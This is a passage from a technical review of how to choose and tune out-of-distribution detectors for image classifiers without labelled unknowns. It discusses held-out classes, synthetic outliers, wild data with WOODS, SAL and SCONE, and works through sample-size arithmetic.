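Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied 20 of these methods to the same CIFAR-10 networks in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for detectors. ID accuracy was 95.06% with every method, but the methods' average AUROC on unknown classes that resemble the known ones ranged from 53.71% to 90.64%.

With ReAct, one could also use the capped activations to classify, and ID accuracy would then depend on the cap. Sun and colleagues measured both on ImageNet:

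| Percentile for the cap | ID accuracy with capped activations | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 75.08% | 58.41% |
| 99 | 75.12% | 44.57% |
| 95 | 74.76% | 35.39% |
| 90 | 73.75% | 31.43% |
| 85 | 72.91% | 34.08% |
| 80 | 71.93% | 41.51% |
| 65 | 67.14% | 74.62% |

Choosing by ID accuracy would select the 99th percentile, where FPR95 is 13 points higher than at the best percentile. The lower accuracy at the 90th percentile is also avoidable because, as Sun and colleagues point out, the system can classify accepted pictures with the original activations. Accuracy is then 75.08% whatever the cap, so it can't help choose one.

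ID data are enough to set the 95% threshold for any detector, even one that assigns scores at random. Such a detector would accept 95% of sunny pictures and also 95% of deer. Every candidate accepts 95% of ID inputs by construction, so we can't rank candidates by their ID acceptance rate.

Labelled ID data can also be used to test whether a detector gives higher scores to pictures that the classifier gets wrong, but this is a different ability from detecting unknown classes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured both for 21 detectors. The highest class probability separated correct from incorrect ID answers with an AUROC of 84.75%. GRAM, which uses statistics of activations from many layers, scored 50.03%, no better than guessing. Yet GRAM had the second-best average rank at detecting unknown inputs, and the highest class probability was among the lower-ranked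 methods. Choosing a detector by how well it finds the classifier's mistakes could therefore favour one that is worse at detecting unknown inputs.

### Borrowed unknowns

Researchers usually tune detectors on images from another dataset that contains none of the known classes. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers tuned on the test images in several earlier papers. OpenOOD reserves separate images for tuning. For CIFAR-10, it uses 1,000 images from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. These images come from 20 classes that are absent from the test data.

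This prevents direct leakage, but some test images still come from the same source as the tuning images. The other TinyImageNet classes make up one of the two "near" test sets, whose pictures show objects much like those in CIFAR-10. The "far" test sets contain digits, textures and scenes. On ImageNet, the tuning images come from OpenImage-O, and the rest of OpenImage-O is one of the three far test sets. A practitioner who tunes on a borrowed dataset can't be sure that it resembles the unfamiliar inputs the system will receive.

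Mondal and colleagues tuned several detectors on each of the sets that OpenOOD offers for tuning and measured FPR95 on the test sets. The results varied so much with the tuning set that the ranking of the detectors could change. A published ranking therefore depends partly on which unknowns the researchers used for tuning, and choosing the tuning set is another selection problem without labels.

### Holding out known classes

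Wild data may eventually supply real unknowns, but before deployment there are none. Mondal and colleagues propose making them from the training set. On CIFAR-10, their procedure works like this:

1. Choose some of the ten classes at random, such as cats and trucks, to play the part of unknown classes.
2. Train a new network of the same design on the other eight classes.
3. Draw several tuning sets with equal numbers of pictures from the eight classes and from the two held-out classes.
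4. Apply the detector to the new network and measure its AUROC on these sets. Repeat this for ten random choices of held-out classes, and search for the detector setting with the highest average AUROC.
5. Do all of this with one, two, three, four and five held-out classes. Draw fresh tuning sets, measure the AUROC of each tuned setting again, and keep the number of classes with the highest result.
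6. Use the corresponding setting with the original network, which knows all ten classes.

Averaging over random choices of held-out classes prevents the result from depending on whether, say, cats are hard to tell from dogs. The procedure assumes that a setting that suits a network with eight classes also suits the one with ten, and that the real unknowns resemble the held-out classes closely enough. Holding out more classes gives a more varied sample of unknowns but makes the new networks less like the original.

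A weakness of step 5 is that it compares AUROCs from different tasks. Detecting one held-out class may be easier than detecting five, whatever the detector's setting. On ImageNet-200, a version of ImageNet with 200 classes, step 5 led to holding out 10 classes for ASH, KNN and PLF. Of the four numbers tried, 10 gave the lowest average AUROC on the real test sets for all three detectors (for KNN, 20 tied with it), but the loss was less than one point each time.

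Mondal and colleagues compared held-out classes with two cheaper substitutes. One is Gaussian noise, meaning images in which every pixel is random. The other is adversarial perturbation, which changes each pixel of an ID image slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss. These are the AUROCs for CIFAR-10 networks with TinyImageNet as the unknowns:

| Detector | Parameters | Tuned on noise | Tuned on perturbed images | Tuned on held-out classes |
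|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 88.30% | 88.06% | 88.64% |
| ASH | 1 | 76.69% | 79.36% | 79.20% |
| KNN | 1 | 91.34% | 91.34% | 91.39% |
| VRA | 3 | 72.49% | 87.94% | 88.57% |
| PLF | 7 | 84.88% | 87.02% | 87.95% |

The method of tuning hardly matters for KNN and ReAct here, but VRA loses 16 points when tuned on noise. Its results also varied greatly between networks, with a standard deviation of 11.6 points. This is probably because noise looks nothing like a photograph, so many settings separate the two almost perfectly, which leaves little basis for choosing among them. A detector with more parameters also has more that could be set badly. Noise can be good enough for tuning a single parameter. Sun and colleagues used it to choose ReAct's cap on ImageNet and arrived at the 90th percentile, the best of the seven they tried.

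Even when a detector has only one parameter, how its value is chosen can matter. On a larger ImageNet network, with iNaturalist's plant and animal photographs as the unknowns, KNN scored 63.79% when tuned on noise and 85.99% when tuned on held-out classes.

Tuning on held-out classes gave the highest AUROC in 22 of the 27 combinations of network and test set for PLF, 17 for VRA, 15 for KNN, 13 for ReAct and 4 for ASH. Mondal and colleagues conclude that the advantage is clearest for detectors with more parameters, but it isn't uniform even for those. They write that held-out classes were best for PLF on all five test sets with the larger ImageNet network, but their figures show this for only three.

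The two losses in that case were on Textures and OpenImage-O, both far test sets. On Textures, PLF scored 95.36% when tuned on noise and 90.28% when tuned on held-out classes. But on SSB-hard, which contains other classes from the full ImageNet, it scored 64.50% when tuned on noise and 73.81% when tuned on held-out classes, probably because held-out ImageNet classes resemble other ImageNet classes more than they resemble close-ups of fabric. Mondal and colleagues had hoped that a detector tuned on such hard cases would also handle the easy ones.

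The same pattern appears when the alternative is OpenOOD's own tuning images:

| Detector and known classes | Unknowns | Tuned on OpenOOD's images | Tuned on held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLF, CIFAR-10 | Near | 89.74% | 86.75% |
| PLF, ImageNet | Near | 76.82% | 78.08% |
| PLF, ImageNet | Far | 95.27% | 91.90% |
| ASH, CIFAR-10 | Near | 75.27% | 77.99% |
| VRA, ImageNet | Far | 94.89% | 91.85% |

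Five detectors and four sets of known classes give 20 comparisons on near unknowns and 20 on far ones. Held-out classes did better in 12 of the near comparisons but only 4 of the far ones, and they did worse in all ten far comparisons on the two versions of ImageNet. The largest loss was 3.4 points. OpenOOD's images also had an advantage because they came from the same source as one of the test sets, so a practitioner's borrowed images might do worse. Held-out classes are therefore a reasonable substitute when the expected unknowns are similar to the known classes, but a riskier one when the unknowns could be anything.

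The main drawback is retraining. On CIFAR-10, the method tried five numbers of held-out classes, with ten random choices of classes for each, which required training 50 new networks. CIFAR-100 required 80, and full ImageNet required 30 for each network design. The same set of networks can be used to tune any number of detectors. Mondal and colleagues found the amount of computation manageable for image classifiers, but acknowledge that it would be high for large language models or for tasks that label every pixel.

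### Synthetic outliers

Some methods imitate an unknown class without retraining. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) does this by removing the logit for an ID picture's known class. For a picture of a dog, for example, the method sets the dog logit to minus infinity, as if the network had no class for dogs. It then chooses the detector setting that best separates the original outputs from the altered ones. This requires only a small labelled ID set and almost no computing time. But the network still learned its activations partly from dogs, so the altered output only approximates how it would respond to an animal it wasn't trained on.

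The FOLD detector measures how sharply the energy curves around an image's activations. Its parameter α, between 0 and 1, controls how much the method first evens out the overall size of the activations. The best value depends on the data. On CIFAR-10, α = 1 gave the best AUROC, 92.46%, but on ImageNet-200 it gave 62.23%, compared with 88.65% for an intermediate value.

Automatic tuning avoided failures of that size. For FOLD and two variants that combine it with ReAct or ASH, automatic tuning matched fixed values of α on CIFAR-10 and scored less than 0.3 points lower on ImageNet-200. It scored 2.2 to 3.5 points lower on CIFAR-100, and on full ImageNet the ReAct variant scored 83.85% with automatic tuning, compared with 88.04% with a fixed α. Park and colleagues describe the automatic results as comparable to the fixed ones, which is too generous for CIFAR-100 and full ImageNet.

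Synthetic outliers can also be made from the activations of ID examples. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) score an image by the gap between its highest logit and the average of the next few. To decide how many logits to include in that average, they blend the activations of at most 100 ID examples and add random noise. They then choose the number that makes the average of the lower-ranked logits differ most between the blends and the real examples. As with noise images, the choice is sound only if real unknowns affect the logits in roughly the way the blends do.

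### Choosing a detector from past results

Tuning a detector does not settle which detector to use, and no method in OpenOOD was best on every dataset. On near unknowns, KNN had the highest AUROC of the 20 methods for CIFAR-10, at 90.64%, but scored only 71.10% for ImageNet. ASH was the best for ImageNet, at 78.17%, but one of the worst for CIFAR-10, at 75.27%.

In *MetaOOD*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) choose a detector using results from earlier datasets. They measure the AUROC of 11 detectors on pairs of datasets, each with one dataset of known classes and one of unknowns. A language model converts short descriptions of the datasets and detectors into lists of numbers, and a regression model learns to predict a detector's performance from these. For a new pair of datasets, the regression model predicts how well each of the 11 detectors will perform, and the user picks the one with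 the highest prediction, without needing labels or trial runs for the new task.

On 24 test pairs, *MetaOOD* achieved a better average rank than all 11 alternatives. These included choosing at random, averaging all the detectors' scores, and always using the detector with the best past average. Another was to ask a language model, GPT-4o mini, to choose a detector based on the descriptions. It recommended OpenMax every time and still came third. Average rank doesn't measure the difference in AUROC, so a clear win by rank may be a small gain in detection.

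The test was also easier than most deployments, because the description of a new task covers the unknowns as well as the known classes. In this test, the best detector depended on the unknowns. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, it was the energy score for handwritten digits (97.45%), OpenMax for SSB-hard (82.53%) and a detector based on Mahalanobis distance for textures (96.83%). The Mahalanobis detector scored only 76.38% on SSB-hard. A practitioner who can't describe the future unknowns can't supply the information needed to tell these cases apart.

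Qin and colleagues meant to keep every dataset in a test pair out of the past results, but they list Textures in both groups of unknowns. For test pairs that include Textures, the past results already covered the same unknown images. They also note that the method may do badly when past datasets are few or unlike the new one.

### Does a more accurate classifier detect better?

If more accurate classifiers made better detectors, developers could at least use ID validation to choose the network a detector runs on. Earlier studies reported a correlation between accuracy and detection performance, but they often compared networks of different designs or used only a few detectors. Krumpl and colleagues tested for the correlation in 56 ImageNet models that were all ResNet-50s but had been trained differently. They ran each model with 21 detectors on eight sets of unknowns.

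Detection improved with ID accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the standard model, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. Most of the models in the lower range had been trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which reduces their accuracy. The positive correlation is therefore of little use for choosing among ordinary, well-trained models, whose ID accuracy was almost unrelated to detection.

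Higher accuracy can help some detectors because they separate correctly classified ID pictures from unknowns better than they separate misclassified ones. Across the 56 models, the highest class probability had an AUROC of 90.72% for correctly classified pictures and 67.70% for misclassified ones. The overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by accuracy. If both figures stayed the same, raising accuracy from 76% to 81% would raise the overall AUROC from 85.2% to 86.3%. GRAM's AUROC was almost the same for both groups, so higher accuracy would barely change it.

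Changes in training can easily outweigh a one-point gain. Krumpl and colleagues found that some techniques for raising accuracy, such as training on blends of two images, compress the activations and make known and unknown inputs overlap more. Detectors that rely on unusually large activations, like ReAct, lost the most. By contrast, GRAM's AUROC averaged only 1.74 points below its value with the standard model.

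The particular combination of model and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than the model or the detector did alone. Krumpl and colleagues therefore recommend the top methods from published benchmarks for networks with standard training. For networks with more elaborate training, they recommend detectors based on distances or activation statistics, such as KNN and GRAM. They tuned the detectors' parameters with examples of unknown inputs, so a practitioner without such examples may get worse results from the same combinations.

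OpenOOD also shows that networks with higher ID accuracy are not always better at detection. On ImageNet, two transformer networks had ID accuracies above 81%, compared with 76.18% for a ResNet-50, but showed no clear advantage in detection. On CIFAR-10, a training method called LogitNorm lowered ID accuracy from 95.06% to 94.30%. Choosing by ID accuracy would have rejected LogitNorm, even though its AUROC on near unknowns was 92.33%, higher than any of the 20 detectors achieved on the standard networks.

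## Can unlabelled wild data choose a detector?

Once a system is running, its wild data contain real unknowns, which could replace the stand-ins in tuning a detector. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, use wild data to train a detector, and they show how the same data could also serve to choose one. They work with a simpler version of the earlier mixture, without covariate-shifted inputs:

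P_wild = (1 − π) P_in + π P_out

In the driving example, the wild data would be a stream of images of cars and deer in sunny weather, with no snow. The share of new classes, π, is unknown.

### Training on the mixture

Ideally, one would train a detector to accept as few new-class inputs as possible, while rejecting at most a share α of ID inputs and keeping the classifier's error below some limit τ. That requires a clean set of new-class inputs, which nobody has. The method of Katz-Samuels and colleagues, called WOODS, therefore minimises the share of wild inputs that the detector accepts:

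minimise (1/m) Σᵢ 1{g(x̃ᵢ) = in}

subject to (1/n) Σⱼ 1{g(xⱼ) = out} ≤ α and (1/n) Σⱼ 1{f(xⱼ) ≠ yⱼ} ≤ τ

Here x̃₁ to x̃ₘ are the wild inputs, and x₁ to xₙ are ID inputs with labels y₁ to yₙ. The detector g outputs "in" or "out", the classifier f predicts a class, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

The detector should accept sunny cars, and the first constraint limits how many it can reject, even though the total seems to penalise accepting them. Once the detector reaches that limit, it can lower the total further only by rejecting more deer.

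A network can't learn from raw counts, so WOODS replaces them with smooth losses based on the energy score. After each pass through the data, WOODS increases the penalty on any constraint that the network violates by more than a set tolerance.

Training on wild data greatly improved detection. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and π = 0.1, WOODS had an average FPR95 of 11.53% over five sets of unknowns, compared with 72.12% for the energy score on a network trained without wild data. ID accuracy fell from 75.96% to 74.79%.

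### Choosing by the accepted share

WOODS has its own settings, such as how fast the penalties grow, and each combination produces another candidate detector. In an appendix, Katz-Samuels and colleagues describe a way to choose among candidates of any kind. Each candidate's threshold is set so that it rejects at most 5% of held-out ID inputs, and the chosen candidate is the one that then accepts the smallest share of held-out wild inputs.

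To see why this works, let R₁ be the share of new-class inputs that a candidate accepts and R₀ the share of ID inputs that it rejects. Then

accepted wild share = π R₁ + (1 − π)(1 − R₀)

If every candidate has R₀ = 0.05, the last term is the same for all of them, so the candidate with the lowest accepted share also has the lowest R₁, whatever π is. At this threshold R₁ is FPR95, so the rule ranks detectors by FPR95 without labels showing which inputs are unknown.

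Suppose 1,000 wild pictures contain 900 sunny cars and 100 deer. Candidates A and B each accept 855 of the cars. A accepts 20 deer and B accepts 40, so their totals are 875 and 895, and the rule picks A.

We can't tell from the total how good A is. A would also accept 875 pictures if 200 were deer and it accepted 115 of them, an FPR95 of 57.5%. But the total does give a minimum for π. If A accepts 95% of the cars, there are at most 921 cars, so at least 79 of the pictures show something new.

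The limit on R₀ is essential. A third candidate that rejected 15% of the cars and accepted 30 deer would have a total of only 795, even though it is worse than A on both cars and deer. *Assessing binary classifiers using only positive and unlabeled data* (2015) warns that counting every unlabelled example as negative can select the wrong model in this way.

The rule also needs several conditions to hold:

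- The ID part of the wild data has the same distribution as the held-out ID data.
- Neither held-out set played any part in training. A detector may have learned to reject the particular wild pictures it trained on.
- The scores are fine enough for a threshold to reject exactly 5% of ID inputs. A detector that gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10 might be able to reject 2% or 9%, but nothing in between.

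The first condition lets the rule get around the earlier result that unlabelled data alone isn't enough to choose between two models. It amounts to assuming that the detector should reject whatever distinguishes the wild data from the ID data.

Under these conditions, with n held-out ID inputs and m held-out wild inputs, the chosen detector satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R₁(chosen) ≤ R₁(best) + (c/π)(εₙ + εₘ), where ε_k = √((V + log(1/δ))/k)

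V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of candidates is, and c is a constant. Katz-Samuels and colleagues derive this from a 2010 theorem by Blanchard, Lee and Scott. Because of the factor 1/π, halving the share of new classes quadruples the data needed for the same guarantee. The theorem doesn't give a value for c, so a practitioner can't use it to calculate how many examples to collect.

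### How many wild examples it takes

A direct calculation can. A and B differ by 20 points in R₁, but by only 2 points in accepted share (0.875 against 0.895), because just a tenth of the pictures show deer. If each candidate scores its own sample of m pictures, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.875 × 0.125 + 0.895 × 0.105)/m) = 0.451/√m

The difference equals three standard errors when m is about 4,600. If deer make up only 1% of the pictures, the accepted shares are 0.9425 and 0.9445, and the required m rises to about 240,000.

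Scoring both candidates on the same pictures lowers these numbers, because pictures that both accept or both reject cancel out. The less often the candidates disagree, the more this helps. In the best case, they reject the same cars and B accepts every deer that A accepts, so they disagree only on the extra deer that B accepts. If their decisions within each group are unrelated, they also disagree on many cars, which adds noise.

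| Share of deer | Separate pictures for each candidate | Same pictures, unrelated decisions | Same pictures, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,600 each | 2,900 | 440 |
| 1% | 240,000 each | 220,000 | 4,500 |

Two versions of one detector will probably be nearer the best case than two detectors that work on different principles.

### Errors in the ID rejection rate

These figures assume that both candidates reject exactly 5% of ID inputs. In practice the threshold comes from a finite sample, so the true rates will differ a little. A difference in R₀ changes the accepted share by (1 − π) times its size, while a difference in R₁ changes it by π times its size. An error in R₀ therefore has the same effect as an error in R₁ that is (1 − π)/π times as large, which is 9 times when π = 0.1 and 99 times when π = 0.01.

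With 10,000 held-out ID pictures, the true rejection rate has a standard deviation of about 0.22 points around 5%. If the errors of two candidates are unrelated, the difference between their rates has a standard deviation of 0.31 points. At π = 0.1, this is equivalent to an error of 2.8 points in R₁, which is small next to the 20-point difference between A and B. At π = 0.01, it is equivalent to an error of about 30 points, which is larger than that difference.

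More wild data won't reduce this error, since it comes from the ID sample. Bringing it down to a third of the difference between A and B would take about 1,700 held-out ID pictures at π = 0.1 and 210,000 at π = 0.01. (The errors partly cancel if the candidates reject mostly the same ID pictures.)

A small mismatch between the held-out ID data and the ID part of the wild data is just as harmful, and collecting more data does not remove it. At π = 0.01, B would overtake A if it rejected 0.2 percentage points more of the sunny cars on the road than A did. Covariate-shifted inputs in the wild data can do much more damage, because rejecting them also improves a detector's score under the rule.

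### How well does this kind of rule work?

Katz-Samuels and colleagues support the rule with theory, but they didn't use it in their main experiments. Instead, they validated on held-out ID images and held-out images that they knew to be OOD. Their results therefore show how well WOODS works when tuned with known OOD images, but not how well it would work if tuned with the rule.

The closest test comes from positive-unlabelled learning, where a model learns to tell positives from negatives using labelled positives and an unlabelled mixture of both. Positives correspond to ID inputs, negatives to new classes and the mixture to wild data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* that many methods in this field use labelled negatives for validation, although the field exists because such labels are hard to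 get.

They tested selection with a proxy for AUROC that treats every unlabelled example as a negative. In terms of detectors, it is the chance that a random wild input gets a higher unusualness score than a random held-out ID input. A wild input is itself ID with probability 1 − π, and the chance is then one half, so

proxy AUROC = π × AUROC + (1 − π) × ½

The proxy ranks detectors in the same order as the true AUROC, and again we don't need to know π, but the differences between detectors are smaller. At π = 0.1, detectors with true AUROCs of 90% and 80% have proxy values of 54% and 53%.

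Wang and colleagues ran 17 algorithms, six of them also in a corrected version, on a task made from CIFAR-10. They compared the proxy with an oracle that chose by accuracy on validation data with true labels. The proxy led to a higher test AUROC than the oracle in 13 of the 23 cases, which is possible because the oracle didn't choose by AUROC. In nine other cases, the proxy's result was less than 2 points lower. In the remaining case, Holistic-PU, the AUROC was 69.45% with the proxy and 90.60% with the oracle.

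This is encouraging, but the task was easier than it would be in most deployments. Half of the test data were negatives, so the differences between candidates shrank far less than they would if only 10% or 1% were negatives.

Some of the models selected using the proxy also had useless accuracy despite a good AUROC. The selected P3MIX-E models, for example, had an AUROC of 92.62% but an accuracy of 50%, because they classified every example as positive. This matters less for detectors, since the user can set the threshold afterwards on ID data.

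Wang and colleagues also point out that removing labelled positives from an unlabelled pool changes its mix. If someone labels and removes 450 of the 900 sunny cars in a batch of 1,000 pictures, deer rise from 10% to 18% of the remainder. This can bias an accuracy estimate that relies on π, but it doesn't change the ranking by accepted share or proxy AUROC if the 450 cars were chosen at random.

### How later methods chose their settings

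Du, Fang and colleagues introduced SAL ("separate and learn") in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024). SAL first picks out wild inputs that are probably out-of-distribution, then trains a detector to tell them from labelled ID inputs.

For the first step, SAL uses gradients. An input's gradient is a list of numbers that describes how the loss on that input would change with each of the network's parameters. Wild inputs have no labels, so SAL calculates their gradients with the class that the network predicts. It subtracts the average gradient of the ID data and finds the direction v in which the remainders are largest overall. Each wild input then gets the score

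τᵢ = ⟨gradientᵢ − average ID gradient, v⟩²

which is the squared length of its remainder along v. Inputs that score above a threshold become candidate outliers. The threshold needs no OOD data, since one can set it so that about 95% of ID inputs fall below it.

The filter makes many mistakes. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, photographs of textures as the unknowns and π = 0.1, it missed 30% of the textures and flagged 3.7% of the wild ID images. Out of 1,000 wild images, it would flag about 70 textures and 33 ID images. At π = 0.05, nearly half of the flagged images would be ID. The final detector's FPR95 still barely rose, from 5.73% at π = 0.1 to 5.77% at π = 0.05. Averaged over five sets of unknowns at π = 0.1, SAL had an FPR95 of 1.88%, compared with 7.80% for the better of two versions of WOODS.

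SAL has other settings besides the threshold. Du and colleagues give a single value for each, such as a weight of 10 on the detector's part of the loss, and describe no validation set. They did compare different numbers of directions v. The FPR95 on textures was 5.73% with one direction and 7.78% when averaging over six. Measuring this required images known to be textures.

The same choice would have been hard to make with the accepted-share rule. At π = 0.1, a difference of 2 points in FPR95 becomes 0.2 points in accepted share. Detecting that difference at three standard errors would take about 510,000 wild images per candidate with separate samples, or 4,400 in the best case with shared ones. The experiments had 25,000 ID images for making wild data. But a wrong choice would have raised FPR95 by only 2 points.

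*LoD* removes the filtering threshold. It labels all the wild data as one additional class and trains a network on this and the labelled ID data. The labels on wild cars conflict with those on the ID cars, so the loss on wild cars stays high, while the loss on deer falls quickly. Clustering the wild images into two groups by average loss then separates ID from OOD images. The other settings again have fixed values, such as three labelled ID images for every wild image in a training batch. LoD's average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 at π = 0.1 was 1.63%, slightly better than SAL's.

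*Medix* (2025) removes wild examples in rounds, as long as this brings the median gradient of the rest closer to the average ID gradient. Its two main settings are how many examples to remove per round and when to stop. The researchers tried four values of each "with the objective of maximizing OOD performance", which a practitioner can't measure without examples known to be OOD. The best number to remove probably also depends on π.

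The settings for these methods were not chosen with the accepted-share rule. Fixed values mean the user doesn't have to search for settings, but they come from experiments on a few small image collections, so a user with other data can't assume they will work well.

### When later unknowns are different

The guarantee covers the new classes that were in the wild data. The ranking of the detectors doesn't depend on π, so it stays the same if deer later become more or less common, but it may change if moose replace the deer.

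Katz-Samuels and colleagues trained three methods on wild data whose unknowns came from a varied collection called 300K Random Images, then tested them on that collection and on five others. Besides WOODS, they used outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be unsure about outliers, and a similar method that trains it to give outliers high energy. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and wild data made up entirely of unknowns (π = 1), FPR95 was:

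| Method | Random Images | House numbers | LSUN-Resize | LSUN-Crop | Textures | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 44.29% | 46.45% | 51.26% | 20.08% | 51.31% | 55.66% |
| Energy training | 43.42% | 56.40% | 54.41% | 17.14% | 52.36% | 54.11% |
| WOODS | 45.61% | 62.13% | 45.87% | 13.48% | 56.83% | 54.57% |

With enough held-out data, the accepted-share rule would choose by the first column and pick energy training. That is the best choice for places, but its regret is 10 points on house numbers and 8.5 on LSUN-Resize. The three methods are so close in the first column that another training run could have put any of them ahead.

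When unknowns made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the wild data, WOODS was the best of the three methods on Random Images and on all five other collections, so the same choice would have had no regret. At 50%, the largest regret would have been 1.4 points. At least among these three methods, a clear winner on the wild data was also a good choice for other unknowns.

The accepted-share rule can also favour a detector that has specialised in the unknowns in the wild data. The second version of WOODS replaces the energy score with a small additional network that learns from the wild data what to reject. When the test unknowns were the same kind as those in the wild data, this version had an average FPR95 of 7.80% on CIFAR-100, compared with 11.53% for the energy version, so the rule would choose it. But the additional network would do no better than guessing without outliers to learn from, whereas the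 energy score would still work to some extent. Katz-Samuels and colleagues therefore expected the energy version to do better on unknowns that differ from those in the wild data, and in some experiments it did. A practitioner who expects new kinds of unknowns has reason to choose the energy version despite its higher accepted share, or to repeat the selection, which requires no labels, whenever new wild data arrive.

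## What if the wild data also contain shifted examples of known classes?

The accepted-share rule assumes that any wild example that doesn't look ID belongs to a new class. In the driving example, this holds only while the weather stays sunny. Once it snows, the wild data also contain cars in snow, which the system should accept and classify.

### The accepted share with three groups

As before, R₁ is the share of new-class inputs that a detector accepts and R₀ the share of ID inputs that it rejects. Let R₂ be the share of covariate-shifted inputs that it rejects. For the three-part mixture that Bai and colleagues describe,

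accepted wild share = π_s R₁ + π_c (1 − R₂) + (1 − π_c − π_s)(1 − R₀)

If every candidate has R₀ = 0.05, the last term is still the same for all of them. But a candidate can now lower the total by rejecting either more deer or more snowy cars. With π_c = 0.5 and π_s = 0.1, rejecting another 1% of the snowy cars lowers the total as much as rejecting another 5% of the deer.

Take 1,000 wild pictures containing 400 sunny cars, 500 snowy cars and 100 deer:

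| Candidate | Sunny cars accepted | Snowy cars accepted | Deer accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 380 | 500 | 0 | 880 |
| B | 380 | 395 | 100 | 875 |

The rule picks B, even though A handles every snowy car and every deer correctly, while B wrongly accepts all the deer and rejects a fifth of the snowy cars. Collecting more wild data would make the rule more likely to pick B. The problem is mild if snowy cars are much rarer than deer, but nobody knows the proportions in the wild data.

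WOODS also minimises the accepted share during training, so the same problem harms its classifier. WOODS rejects an input when its energy is above 0, which is possible only if every logit is negative. Raising a snowy car's energy therefore lowers the logit for "car", which the classifier also uses.

Bai and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. Half of their wild data were CIFAR-10 images with added noise, and a tenth were pictures of house numbers, which served as the new class. A network trained with WOODS on this mixture classified 52.76% of noisy images correctly, compared with 75.05% for a network trained without wild data.

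### An energy margin

The method that Bai and colleagues propose, SCONE, keeps the WOODS problem but makes its limit on ID inputs stricter:

(1/n) Σⱼ 1{E(xⱼ) ≥ η} ≤ α

The margin η is zero or negative, and η = 0 gives WOODS. With η = −10, nearly all ID inputs must have an energy below −10, while a wild input is still rejected only if its energy is above 0.

Without a margin, the boundary between accepting and rejecting can sit right at the edge of the ID data, leaving snowy cars on the rejected side. With a margin of −10, energy must rise by at least 10 between a typical sunny car and any rejected picture. If the network's output can't change that much over a short distance, the energy of pictures that closely resemble sunny cars stays below 0. Deer are further away, so their energy can still rise above 0. Training still pushes snowy cars towards rejection, but that push is only part of the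 objective, whereas the limit on ID energy is a constraint the network has to meet.

Bai and colleagues prove a version of this for two classes. Let f be the difference between the two logits, so that its sign decides the class, and set the logits to f/2 and −f/2. Their proposition requires that:

- every shifted input lies within a distance δ of some ID input of the same class, measured on the network's features;
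- f changes by at most L per unit of distance;
- every ID input is classified correctly and has an energy below η.

If η < −log 2 − ½Lδ, every shifted input is then accepted and classified correctly.

The proof follows from the formula for energy, which implies that |f| > −2η − 2 log 2 whenever the energy is below η. With η = −4, |f| is more than 6.6 for every ID input. If L = 3 and δ = 2, f can change by at most 6 between a snowy car and the nearest sunny one, so f still has the correct sign for the snowy car and is at least 0.6 from zero.

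The proposition establishes correct classification near the ID data and gives a reason to try a margin, but it doesn't help with choosing one. Checking δ would require labels for the shifted inputs. L isn't fixed either, since a network can lower its ID energy by doubling its logits, which also doubles L. The claim about acceptance is trivial because, with logits of f/2 and −f/2, energy can never exceed −log 2, so this simplified detector accepts every input, including deer.

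In experiments the margin had a large effect, which depended on the share of noisy images in the wild data. House numbers made up 10% throughout:

| Noisy share of wild data | OOD accuracy, no margin | OOD accuracy, η = −10 | FPR95, no margin | FPR95, η = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.4% | 76.5% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 73.7% | 78.3% | 1.5% | 10.6% |
| 20% | 65.6% | 80.7% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 52.8% | 84.7% | 2.1% | 10.9% |
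| 90% | 52.8% | 86.2% | 1.8% | 13.7% |

Adding more noisy images made the classifier worse at handling noise unless a margin was used, in which case it got better at handling noise but more house numbers were accepted.

### Eight margins with nearly the same ID accuracy

The margin is a hyperparameter, and for one mixture (50% noisy images, 10% house numbers) Bai and colleagues give full results for eight values:

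| Margin η | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | FPR95 | Wild share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.87% | 52.77% | 2.11% | 58.49% |
| −0.1 | 94.87% | 53.24% | 2.16% | 58.32% |
| −0.5 | 94.85% | 54.22% | 2.31% | 58.16% |
| −1 | 94.88% | 55.55% | 2.56% | 57.53% |
| −2 | 95.00% | 58.47% | 3.19% | 55.54% |
| −10 | 94.65% | 84.69% | 10.86% | 17.30% |
| −20 | 94.81% | 84.57% | 19.04% | 16.23% |
| −50 | 94.83% | 84.56% | 19.24% | 16.20% |

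ID accuracy is highest at η = −2, where OOD accuracy is 58.47%. OOD accuracy is highest at η = −10, where ID accuracy is lowest. Choosing the margin by ID accuracy therefore has a regret of 26.2 points, compared with an average of 18.7 points for picking one at random.

ID accuracy is uninformative here rather than misleading, because it hardly differs between the margins. The best and worst are 0.35 points apart. An accuracy of 95% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.22 points, so eight equally good models, each tested on its own 10,000 images, would typically differ by about 0.6 points from best to worst. Using the same images for all eight reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. If exactly one of two models is right on 4% of the images, the difference in their accuracies has a standard error of 0.2 points. With another sample of ID images, a different margin could easily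 have come first, and five of the eight have an OOD accuracy below 60%.

On a larger task, with 100 ImageNet classes as the ID data, ID accuracy happened to be higher with a margin (87.64%) than without one (86.49%). OOD accuracy was also higher with a margin, at 65.34% compared with 44.46%.

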